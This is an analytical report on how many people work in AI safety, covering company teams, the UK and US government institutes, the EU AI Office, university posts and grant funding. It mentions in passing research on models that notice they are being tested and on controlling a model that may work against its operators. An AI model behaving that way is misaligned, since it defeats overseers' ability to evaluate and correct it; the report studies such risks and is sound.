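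The best argument for a separate team is that an engineer with a launch date has a reason to accept a risk that a colleague without one would refuse. According to NeuronFeed, Campbell testified in court that Microsoft deployed OpenAI's GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model. The example supports having a separate body, but it also shows that such a body needs the power to stop a launch. Even a body without that power has some use, since Campbell could point to a specific step that had been skipped.

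Product teams also have little reason to spend a year on the risks of systems that do not exist yet. Campbell recalled that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined and later became more like a product-focused organisation. A separate team can have its own budget and work only on long-term risks, and outsiders can at least notice if the company closes it. Such a team still faces pressure, however. Sharma, who led a dedicated team at Anthropic, wrote on leaving that there were constant "pressures to set aside what matters most".

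The argument for embedding is that safety problems arise in the teams that build and run a company's systems. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its review system could vet them, and each one that its monitors flagged needed a human decision. A larger review team would have helped only for a while, and the people who had built the environments knew them best, so during the April freeze Anthropic asked them to test and fix their own. Security is similar, because requiring every internal service to verify the identity of every other one creates work for whoever runs each service. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out the company's safety goals, states that many of them will need large efforts across many departments. Product engineers also understand the trade-off between safeguards and usefulness better than a team that doesn't ship products.

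Anthropic's experience that spring partly supports both sides. Ordinary engineers repaired the environments, but a dedicated quality and monitoring team rebuilt the system around them, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training. Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use too long. A company that relied only on its ordinary engineers would have had nobody to catch those mistakes. It seems better to have both a dedicated team that sets and checks the standards and engineers throughout the company who have time to meet them.

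The two views produce very different headcounts. Suppose that, besides the 119 people whom Glass.ai found, another 1,000 of Anthropic's 2,000 employees each spent a tenth of their time on safety. The company would then have:

- 119 dedicated posts, or 6 per cent of staff
- 219 full-time equivalents, or 11 per cent
- 1,119 people who do some safety work, or 56 per cent

Someone who favours separate safety teams would tend to quote the first figure, while a company that embeds its safety work could honestly quote the third. Outsiders can roughly check the first by looking for people and teams, but checking the other two requires records of how employees spend their time.

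Reorganisations also affect the two measures differently. If a company closes a safety team of 20 and moves its members into product groups, the count of dedicated posts immediately falls by 20. The FTE figure might not change at first, then drop over the following months as product deadlines take up more of their time. Kolter's statement that other teams do "some" of the closed teams' research is consistent with either a stable or a falling FTE figure.

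Making safety part of every engineer's job also affects who gets hired, because the company advertises for engineers and selects them mainly for engineering skill. Someone with good safety research but little industry experience may compete well for a post on a separate safety team, but would struggle to get one of these jobs.

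## Government posts in Britain, the United States and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, employs more than 100 technical staff to test frontier models and study their risks. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), probably has about 30. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. The British institute and CAISI both test models before release by agreement with the companies, and neither can order a company to do anything.

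| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | more than 100 (own figure, undated) | about 30 (estimate for 2026) |
| Yearly budget | £66 million, or about $88 million | about $15 million in fiscal 2026 |
| Advertised pay | £65,000–£145,000 (September 2026) | $120,579–$195,200 (December 2025) |
| Hiring in late September 2026 | yes, from junior to principal level | none of its six teams |
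| Nationality | any, in principle | US citizens only |

### Budgets and headcounts

The British total is a little uncertain. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, from May 2026, gives "roughly 100 employees", whereas the institute claims over 100 technical staff and also has policy, operations and strategy teams. The newspaper may have rounded down, or the institute may have grown since. McAleese counted only 50 technical staff there in September 2025. If the institute already had 100 by then, that undercount alone made his technical total for the whole field about 8 per cent too low.

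For CAISI, an estimate can start from the budget. In fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, it had $10 million from Congress and about $5 million from a two-year loan out of the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pot for improving government technology. IFP, a think tank also known as the Institute for Progress, worked out in 2026 what it would cost CAISI to carry out all its tasks. It assumed a salary of $195,200 and an all-in cost of about $350,000 per person. It then added 10 per cent for other overheads and, on top of that subtotal, 18 per cent for contractors, grants and computing. On those assumptions one post costs:

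$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 = about $454,000 a year

Dividing each proposed budget by that cost gives a rough number of posts.

| Yearly funding | Origin of the figure | Posts it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation for fiscal 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | The appropriation plus half the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | House bill H.R. 9363 | 44 |
| $27 million | The president's request for fiscal 2027 | 59 |
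| $84 million | IFP's estimate of the full need | 185 |
| $100 million | Representative Jay Obernolte's estimate | 220 |

The real numbers could be somewhat higher, because anyone below the top of the pay scale costs less. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written in mid-2026, supports the estimate of 33. It puts the British institute's staff at more than three times CAISI's. IFP assumes one support worker for every six to ten technical staff. At that ratio, the British institute has 110 to 117 employees, so CAISI would have fewer than 39. The same ratio implies that 28 to 30 of the estimated 33 employees are technical staff.

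The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026. Unless other money has replaced it, CAISI can now pay for about 22 people, a third fewer than last year. NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, updated on 30 September 2026, the last day of the fiscal year, lists all six of the centre's teams as "not hiring at this time". NIST gives no reason. The political changes described below may matter as much, but the impending loss of a third of its budget would be a good reason for the centre not to recruit.

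Obernolte, a California Republican who sponsors H.R. 9363, told a House hearing in July 2026 that CAISI would probably need "closer to $100 million a year". His bill would authorise $20 million. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer instead attributes the withdrawal to a procedural rule that stops House bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was $20 million. Congress would still have to appropriate any money the bill authorised.

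IFP wants a larger CAISI, so its $84 million is an advocate's estimate, but it is close to what Britain already spends. The British institute's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used, nearly six times CAISI's budget. (The newspaper also mentions £360 million of government backing, which presumably covers several years.) The gap is far wider as a share of total government spending. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain by that measure.

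Salaries take up a modest part of the British budget. Paying 117 employees £145,000 each, the highest salary the institute advertises, plus pension contributions of about £21,600 each, would cost £19.5 million before payroll taxes, or 30 per cent of the £66 million budget. Much of the rest goes to computing and outside research, including grants through the Alignment Project. Still, the institute could add ten researchers for less than £2 million, while ten more posts at CAISI would use up almost half of CAISI's appropriation.

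### Pay and hiring rules

The top advertised salaries are almost identical. The New York Times converts Britain's £145,000 to about $195,000, and NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, a December 2025 notice for a research scientist, lists a maximum of $195,200. CAISI's minimum is higher, at $120,579 against roughly $87,000 in Britain. British pay therefore can't explain why the institute grew faster, although an American researcher who turns down a San Francisco company usually gives up more than a British researcher who turns down one in London.

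Britain pays these salaries by working outside its normal pay scales. According to the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, the job is outside the civil service's pay framework for digital and data staff, and each salary combines an ordinary base with a "technical allowance". At the highest level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The 28.97 per cent pension contribution applies only to the base.

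The American government can also exceed its usual pay limits. IFP notes that NIST can pay senior researchers more than $195,200 under special authorities for scientific and senior-level staff. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the practical ceiling across federal pay scales at about $250,000, only about a quarter more than Anthropic pays its fellows.

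At the July hearing, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave pay as a reason for CAISI's difficulties. He said the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and he wanted an organisation that could attract them for "tours of duty". The British institute has the same problem. The New York Times describes recruiting there as a challenge and reports that many of its researchers turned down multimillion-dollar packages to join. Despite the lower pay, the institute has hired more than 100 technical people.

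Government is also often criticised for hiring slowly. For at least some technical posts at CAISI, NIST used direct-hire authority, which speeds up hiring by letting an agency skip the normal rating and ranking of applicants and the preference for military veterans. An agency may use it for occupations where candidates are scarce, and the notice for a post on CAISI's Frontier Assessment team refers to a "severe shortage of candidates". In March 2026 NIST was still asking its outside advisers how to recruit AI researchers faster, according to a NIST slide presentation (2026). By the end of September CAISI had the authority to hire quickly but had no vacancies.

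The British hiring process is long. Applicants for the red team, which tries to break the safeguards on companies' models, can face an initial assessment, a screening call, a research interview, a technical test, a behavioural interview and a final conversation with senior leaders. But the institute recruits at different levels through the same advert, from early-career researchers, at £65,000, to principal scientists.

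A technical post at CAISI is also less secure than people might expect a government job to be. The Frontier Assessment notice describes an appointment that the agency may extend for up to four years without a new competition. The appointment may begin with a one-year trial, after which the employee loses the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". Limited terms create regular vacancies, provided the agency still has the budget to replace people who leave.

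### Three names and a run of directors

The American centre opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that "censorship and regulations" had been presented as national security. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found the centre's main role "more or less the same", with the centre still testing models and dealing with companies on a voluntary basis. The new mission put more weight on national security and foreign models. Congress kept the centre's funding at $10 million a year from fiscal 2024 through fiscal 2026.

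In September 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name. The change followed President Trump's order that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*.

Changes of director have been more disruptive. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had served in the Department of Energy during Trump's first term, took over that month and resigned about three months later. The Commerce Department gave no reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head while keeping his existing job. Morris reported in *Federal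 AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* that the department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks. In early November the centre still had none, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Control over the staff has also been moving towards the White House. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to transfer three of CAISI's senior officials there. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had reportedly invited six months earlier to co-manage the centre. On the estimate above, three people would be about a tenth of the staff. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office,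 which raised concerns about the centre's independence. It isn't clear whether anyone will fill the three officials' posts.

Researchers may care even more about whether they can publish. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from releasing its model assessments, and ABC News said in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. However, the centre's website does carry an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. A scientist who spends two years at CAISI without publishing has less to show the next employer. The British institute also keeps some findings private, but it promises recruits opportunities to publish.

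The British institute has also had an interim director since September 2025, Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, and it kept hiring. The lack of a permanent director therefore doesn't by itself stop recruitment. The institute had a secure budget and support from the prime minister's office. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, announced it in November 2023, and it has survived the change to a Labour government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, went on to advise Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer.

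No statute authorises CAISI, as the America First Policy Institute points out, so a commerce secretary can reorganise it without asking Congress. H.R. 9363 would give it a statutory basis, and Transformer suggests that the added stability might help it attract staff. A Senate bill would do the same and would also extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts until 2035, according to congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). A broader draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million and impose new audit duties on companies.

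A statute would stop a minister from closing or merging the centre at will, but it would not make up for a small budget. Britain's institute also began with a prime minister's announcement and has no regulatory powers, yet it is several times larger. Money and steady political support seem to explain most of the difference between the two, and pay and hiring procedure considerably less. Money has the most direct effect, since even an ideal director with White House support could not have employed 100 technical staff on $15 million.

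### Technical staff per developer

How far these numbers go depends on how many companies each body has to examine. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* lists five developers that work with CAISI: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. Assume that the British institute examines the same five, that it has exactly 100 technical staff and CAISI 30, and that all of them work on testing. Then:

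- UK: 100 ÷ 5 = 20 technical staff per developer
- US: 30 ÷ 5 = 6 technical staff per developer

The last assumption overstates the number of staff per developer at both bodies. The British institute also researches solutions, such as ways to keep control of a model that doesn't behave as intended. If half its staff do that, 10 per developer remain. At CAISI, the Applied Systems team studies AI in everyday use, and the Partnerships team handles agreements and guidelines. If the six teams are of equal size, the other four have 20 people, or 4 per developer.

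CAISI also examines foreign models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists looking for hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems among its duties, and it has already assessed models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. Including those two brings the total to seven developers and lowers the figure to about three people per developer. A team of three could run existing tests on a new model, but it would struggle to design new tests for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry at the same time for a company that may release several models a year.

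The published results are consistent with that gap. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found but none from CAISI, Transformer reports. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's staff, since the centre may have passed on findings that the companies didn't credit or that the government wanted kept quiet. Transformer describes CAISI's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington.

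Neither body is guaranteed access to all the information it needs. The New York Times reports that the British researchers do not receive information about how leading models are trained, while the institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both may be true if the companies share some plans but withhold the details. More staff would not solve this, because the companies choose what to share.

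### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office has legal powers over AI companies. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the sections of the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a model's provider, evaluate the model directly or through outside experts, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

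In 2025 the Commission put the office's total staff at more than 125. Most of them cannot be safety staff, because the office also supports European AI companies, promotes the use of AI and helps national authorities apply the rest of the act. One unit deals specifically with AI safety, but its size is not established, so the calculation above cannot be reliably repeated for the EU. To match Britain's 20 technical staff for each of the same five developers, the office would have needed 100 technical staff, about four-fifths of its 2025 total.

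The AI Office also has a wider task than the British and American bodies, which can choose which models to test. It must supervise every provider that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including Meta, the French company Mistral and Chinese developers. As a regulator, it needs lawyers as well as engineers, because a company facing a fine of 3 per cent of turnover will contest the evidence. Some of the new European posts will therefore suit people trained in law or policy better than graduates of a technical fellowship.

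### Who may apply

Citizenship rules exclude more people from these posts than any other requirement. CAISI employs only US citizens, so an Indian or British researcher who has finished a fellowship in Berkeley cannot take a job at its San Francisco office. The Commission generally requires its staff to be citizens of an EU country. The AI Security Institute is much more open. It "may be able to offer roles" to people of any nationality and encourages applications from those who do not meet the civil service's usual nationality rules. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who joined after Harvard, is one of the leaders of its red team.

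Security checks narrow the field further. Every recruit to the British red team needs a criminal record check and basic clearance, and the institute strongly prefers people who could also pass a counter-terrorist check. Recent arrivals in Britain can find that difficult. CAISI's requirements vary by post. For one job on its cyber team, NIST would consider only applicants who already held a TS/SCI clearance, which gives access to top-secret intelligence and requires sponsorship by a government agency or contractor. In practice, this ruled out almost anyone whose experience came from a safety fellowship rather than from intelligence, the armed forces or a defence company.

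The Frontier Assessment post required no existing clearance, but applicants needed a year of specialised experience at a fairly senior federal grade or the equivalent. Education could not substitute for this, so a doctorate would help only if the applicant could present the research as experience. Unpaid work counted, so a three-month fellowship might supply a quarter of the year. Résumés had to fit on two pages, because NIST does not read a third. Applicants also had to accept drug testing and disclose their finances every year.

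Location is a smaller obstacle, except for researchers who cannot leave countries such as India or Brazil. CAISI's staff work in person in Washington or San Francisco. The British institute is in central London but allows hybrid working, and some recruits can use government offices in Birmingham, Bristol, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh or Salford.

There are a few ways to work with CAISI without an ordinary federal job. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentioned guest researchers and collaborations with nonprofits. Although hiring has stopped, the Applied Systems team still takes part in a research associateship programme run by the National Academies. These places give experience inside government, but they are temporary.

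In late 2026, the British institute in London was probably the most promising government employer for an American who had just finished a technical fellowship. A German could apply there or to the AI Office. An Indian researcher could apply only to the British institute, and would need a security clearance and a visa. These rules give each government a smaller pool of candidates than the AI companies have, because the companies can sponsor visas and rarely require a clearance.

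## University posts

There is no census of the professors, postdocs and doctoral students who work mainly on AI safety. (A postdoc is a researcher with a doctorate who works in a professor's group, usually for a few years.) Existing lists serve other purposes. 80,000 Hours' *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety* is for people looking for a place to do a doctorate, and had just under 60 entries in early 2025. Researchers apply to join the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community*, which is aimed partly at professors who want funding for students. A professor who needs neither students nor money could easily be missing from both.

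### Why academics are hard to count

AI safety positions are hard to count even at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, whose purpose is AI safety. One of its researchers put the number at about 18 technical full-time equivalents in 2025, but its *Our People* page also lists affiliated professors who have other commitments. Emma Pierson, for example, also belongs to Berkeley's general AI laboratory and to a group in computational precision health.

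At the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, Maksym Andriushchenko's group is called AI Safety and Alignment, so most of its members presumably work mainly on safety. His colleague Jonas Geiping leads a large team that studies both safety and efficiency, and an outsider can't tell how many of its members work mainly on safety.

Job titles are a poor guide to which university posts involve AI safety. Of five recent British adverts for research posts in this area, only two have "AI safety" in the title: the University of Oxford's *Research Assistant on AI Safety* (2026) and King's College London's *Postdoctoral Research Associate/Fellow (technical AI safety)* (2026). Two more, from Oxford's Witt Lab for Trust in AI, have "security" in the title instead: *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in AI + Security* (2026) and *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in AI + Security (Early Career Fellowship)*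 (2026). The title of the fifth, *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, doesn't mention AI, though the job is to study how AI affects biosecurity.

A list of safety organisations, such as the one behind the 2025 figure of 1,100, will miss most academics who work on safety. The alternative is to estimate what fraction of academic work is relevant. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, by technicalities, did this for neighbouring fields and concluded that academics contributed at least on the same order as the effective altruism movement's own safety effort, though technicalities had little confidence in the particular numbers. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* used a similar method and also allowed for academics outside computer science, but its 2022 range was too wide to be conclusive.

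### Safety's share of AI papers

AI safety papers are easier to count than the people working on AI safety, and the best-known measure comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reports that the Observatory found AI safety made up about 2 per cent of AI research. According to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024), the figure covers 2017 to 2022 and comes from more than 260 million scholarly publications. The Observatory had to write its own definition of safety research because no journal or standard category defines the field.

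The newer tables in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* cover English-language articles from 2019 to 2024, but do not give safety's share of AI research. American institutions contributed to 11,829 safety articles, or 21 per cent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. Carnegie Mellon leads with 646, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588. Berkeley has 412, or about 69 a year. Eighteen people at one centre are unlikely to have written most of those, so much of Berkeley's safety research, on this broad definition, probably comes from elsewhere in the university.

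A more recent measure covers the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified all 55,794 papers they accepted from 2019 to mid-2026, using titles and abstracts. Safety's share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 1 per cent in 2022 and 8.3 per cent in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. The two measures aren't directly comparable. The conference method gives only 0.7 per cent for 2019 to 2022, so the observatory's 2 per cent probably reflects a broader definition of safety. A looser definition is therefore unlikely to explain the 8.3 per cent. However, a classification based only on titles and abstracts will include some papers that aren't about safety and miss some that are.

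A list of safety organisations also leaves out much of the work in the conference data. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with available full texts, only 150 had a detectable link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. The search probably missed some links, and some of the other 804 papers will have come from companies. Still, most of the growth seems to come from researchers outside the organisations that people usually count.

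The number of posts is hard to estimate from the number of papers. The 999 safety papers accepted in 2026 represent about 500 full-time equivalents (FTE) if each took half a year of one person's time, and about 1,500 if each took a year and a half. Either total could consist of a few hundred specialists or of several thousand people who each spend a small part of the year on safety.

### Short contracts and low pay

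All five British university posts are temporary. The table compares them with a job at the government's AI Security Institute, advertised as *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*.

| Post | Yearly pay | Length | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Oxford, research assistant | £35,681–£39,424 | to October 2027 | – |
| University of Oxford, postdoc in AI security | £39,424–£47,779 | to December 2027 | Open Philanthropy |
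| University of Oxford, postdoc in security theory | £39,424–£47,779 | 24 months | Schmidt Sciences |
| King's College London, postdoc | £45,031–£63,350 | fixed term | Open Philanthropy |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, research associate | – | 12 months | – |
| AI Security Institute, alignment red team | £65,000–£145,000 | – | UK government |

The contracts are short because they are funded by short grants. A university that appoints a permanent professor commits to paying a salary for decades, which a two-year grant can't cover. Outside funders therefore mostly pay for temporary researchers in the groups of professors who already have permanent jobs. Oxford's research assistant would have had the post for about a year, and any extension would have depended on a project review and further funding.

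The AI Security Institute and King's College London are both in London, but the institute's lowest salary is higher than the college's highest. Companies pay much more. The top of Oxford's postdoc scale is about $64,000 at the exchange rate used for the institute's budget above. Anthropic pays its fellows, who may lack a doctorate, at a rate about three times as high.

Academics also have less computing power. The AI Security Institute offers its grantees cloud computing for experiments "beyond typical academic reach" (*The Alignment Project*). The launch terms, quoted in Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025), included up to £5 million of computing. If this was the total for the whole programme, an even split among 60 projects would give each about £83,000 ($111,000). That would last one fellow a little over seven months at the rate Anthropic budgets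 for its fellows' research costs.

Money alone does not solve the problem of access to models. Many safety questions concern how people use a model after its release, and the company that runs the model holds the records of that use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that existing monitoring software makes it increasingly feasible to give outside researchers structured access, but that doing so will probably also require legal protection from liability. Without it, academics would have to rely on partnerships, which a company can decline.

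### The Alignment Project's first round

The Alignment Project is an international fund for alignment research, led by the AI Security Institute and supported by governments, companies and charities. It opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. In February 2026, the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants and a new total of £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. That averages about £450,000 per project.

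The £27 million (about $36 million) is a large sum for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight projects by Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, at about $12 million. The £27 million is three times that, though it has to last some projects two years.

The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of under 7.5 per cent. The funded projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. At the average grant size, another £18.5 million would have paid for the other 41 shortlisted projects.

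Neither announcement gives the universities' share. Start-ups, nonprofits and independent teams could also apply, according to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. Of the three projects the institute chose to describe, two belong to professors. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. The third grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

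The grants can either create posts or buy the time of people who already have one. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) allows salaries for new postdocs and doctoral students as well as for existing professors, and states no preference. Several of the other terms favour people already in place:

- Projects normally start about two weeks after the university signs the agreement, although applicants may ask for time to recruit.
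- The recommended length is 6 to 24 months, and the money is not meant to cover a full four-year doctorate.
- Training is not an eligible cost, because the institute expects teams to have the necessary skills already.
- If the lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends.

The ELLIS Institute reports that its grant will pay five researchers to work full-time for two years on "test awareness", a model's ability to notice that someone is testing it, but doesn't specify whether they are new recruits. At Stanford, three professors in established fields such as statistics and electrical engineering are involved in two funded projects, one on a mathematical model of how training produces misaligned systems and one on the data needed to capture people's honest preferences. *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, from Stanford's department of management science and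 engineering, mentions no new posts.

If a researcher costs £90,000 a year, about twice an Oxford postdoc's salary to allow for pension, overheads and equipment, £27 million would pay for roughly 150 people for two years. If half of the money goes to people who already have jobs, it would fund about 75 new temporary posts. This would be a substantial addition to a field that has been growing by perhaps 140 to 230 FTEs a year, but most of the posts would end by 2028 unless someone renewed the funding.

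Renewal of the funding is uncertain. In February the government promised a second round for that summer. By August the AI Security Institute had closed applications and said it was "unlikely" to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A professor who had planned to use second-round money to keep a postdoc would have had to find another funder.

### Universities as the main place to grow

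Universities could in one sense expand faster than any other kind of employer, because they already employ the researchers. A statistician who moves a third of her time to alignment adds 0.33 FTE without anyone creating a post, finding an office or training a manager. The 740 or so unsuccessful applications to the Alignment Project suggest that many researchers would do this if somebody paid for it. Some of those proposals must have been weak, but the 41 that the institute shortlisted and then rejected had at least passed a first review.

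Professors also provide the supervision that the rest of the field lacks. If a new professor takes one doctoral student a year and each stays for five years, then from the fifth year on the group has five students and one graduates every year. To match that, a safety nonprofit would need to give a senior researcher about as much time for teaching as the professor has, and few nonprofits can spare it.

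Academics can also choose questions that a company has no commercial reason to ask, and publish the answers. The ELLIS team plans to release its test-awareness tools openly. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, supported the Alignment Project, arguing that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". OpenAI's money makes the teams it funds slightly less independent, but a professor with a permanent post can withstand losing a grant more easily than a nonprofit that depends on donations.

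The main objection is that universities are slow. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 will finish between 2030 and 2032. Anyone who expects the most dangerous systems before then will see little value in the first few cohorts. Grants for existing staff avoid this delay, which is a good reason to prefer them if time is short, but they do not create jobs for newcomers.

Academic freedom also has a drawback, since a funder can't direct professors to the most urgent problems. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference data, 657 were about interpretability and only nine were about control, meaning methods of preventing harm from a model that may be working against its operators. Conferences are an imperfect guide because much control research appears in reports and workshops. Still, the imbalance suggests that more academic funding would mostly support the kinds of research academics already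 do, unless the funder sets the topics, as the Alignment Project partly did.

Growth in universities could even make permanent posts harder to find. The imaginary professor with one graduate a year would train about 25 new researchers over a 30-year career but vacate only one professorship. The other 24 would have to find work at companies, government bodies and nonprofits, or leave the field. Universities are a good place to add research quickly and to train people for the 2030s. But they can be the main source of lasting jobs only if they also create many more permanent professorships, which grants of two years or less do not pay for.

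## How many people would be enough

People who say AI safety has too few paid positions usually rely on an argument from scale and neglect:

1. Advanced AI could do very great harm.
2. Few people are working to prevent that harm.
3. More people would make it less likely.
4. Therefore the field needs more posts.

The argument does not include a number, so people estimate one by comparing the AI safety field with other large projects or with the workforce that is making AI more capable.

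### Testing the argument

The argument can work even if the harm is unlikely. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a billion people, which is 10 million deaths on average. If 1,000 extra workers cut that chance from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent, they would prevent 100,000 deaths on average, or 100 each. If they had no effect on the risk, they would prevent none, however large the harm. A sceptic can also dispute the 1 per cent. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, calls alignment an important unsolved problem but acknowledges disagreement about how much risk a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would pose.

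Few people work on AI safety by any available count, whether the field has 1,100 full-time workers or the "few thousand" that 80,000 Hours estimates. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the published version of a talk at a machine learning conference, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan put the number of people worldwide whose innovations improve AI systems at "hundreds of thousands". He mentioned the figure in passing, but even if it is several times too high, far more people improve AI systems than work on AI safety.

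Neglect matters because it suggests that valuable work is still undone. Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". They were presenting a tool for automating research, so they had a reason to stress the shortage, but managers elsewhere in the field also describe unmet needs.

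The weakest premise is that more people would reduce the risk. One reason to doubt it is diminishing returns, since the most promising projects tend to get staff first. If useful output grew with the square root of the number of workers, a field nine times as large would produce three times as much. Nobody has measured how output grows with the number of workers in AI safety. A small field may even get increasing returns for a while, for example when a new team can check an older team's work.

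Extra research also helps less if it repeats the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues point out that safety researchers can't measure directly whether an advanced system would misbehave in a dangerous situation. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal. If everyone makes the same wrong assumption in that judgement, more studies will only make the conclusion look better supported. A standard formula for averaging equally uncertain results shows how strong the effect can be. If the errors of any two studies have a correlation of r, then n studies are worth only this many independent ones:

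n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.2 between studies, ten studies are worth 3.6 independent ones, 100 are worth 4.8, and no number is worth more than five. This favours hiring people who use different methods over adding more people to existing teams.

Even correct safety research reduces risk only if the companies building AI act on it. When Microsoft released GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board had evaluated it, the problem wasn't a lack of researchers. Some safety research also makes models more useful, which may lead companies to deploy them sooner.

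There is weak evidence that more people would help. In their safety documents, AI companies credit the British institute with several discoveries and its much smaller American counterpart with none. It seems reasonable to expect more people to help where the work is specific, somebody can supervise it, and a company or government will use the result. For the field as a whole, the premise is plausible but unproven.

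Even if the field needs more labour, it doesn't necessarily need more positions, because temporary transfers like Anthropic's, and grants that pay for existing academics' time, add labour without creating vacancies. New positions are better when the work will last for years or needs people who don't already have a suitable job.

### Yardsticks

A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* compared McAleese's total of 1,100 with employment in climate work to hint at how "puny" it was. McAleese replied with a list of scientific and engineering projects. The table includes climate work, those projects, and the people whose work improves AI. For the last group, it uses the lowest number that fits Narayanan's "hundreds of thousands".

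| Yardstick | People | Multiple of 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| UK green jobs, 2023 | 690,900 FTE | 628 |
| Apollo programme | about 400,000 | 364 |
| People improving AI worldwide | at least 200,000 | 182 |
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, 2020 | about 5,000 | 4.5 |
| ITER fusion experiment, since 2006 | about 5,000 | 4.5 |
| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | about 3,000 | 2.7 |
| CERN, researchers on site | about 3,000 | 2.7 |

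The green jobs figure, from Britain's Office for National Statistics, covers one country, while the 1,100 covers the world. Another commenter objected that green jobs are not research jobs. Many green workers install or run technology that already works. Using the figure as a target for AI safety assumes that the field has reached a similar stage, with known solutions that thousands of organisations need help to apply. That is true of some safeguards, but not of methods for controlling a system more capable than its makers.

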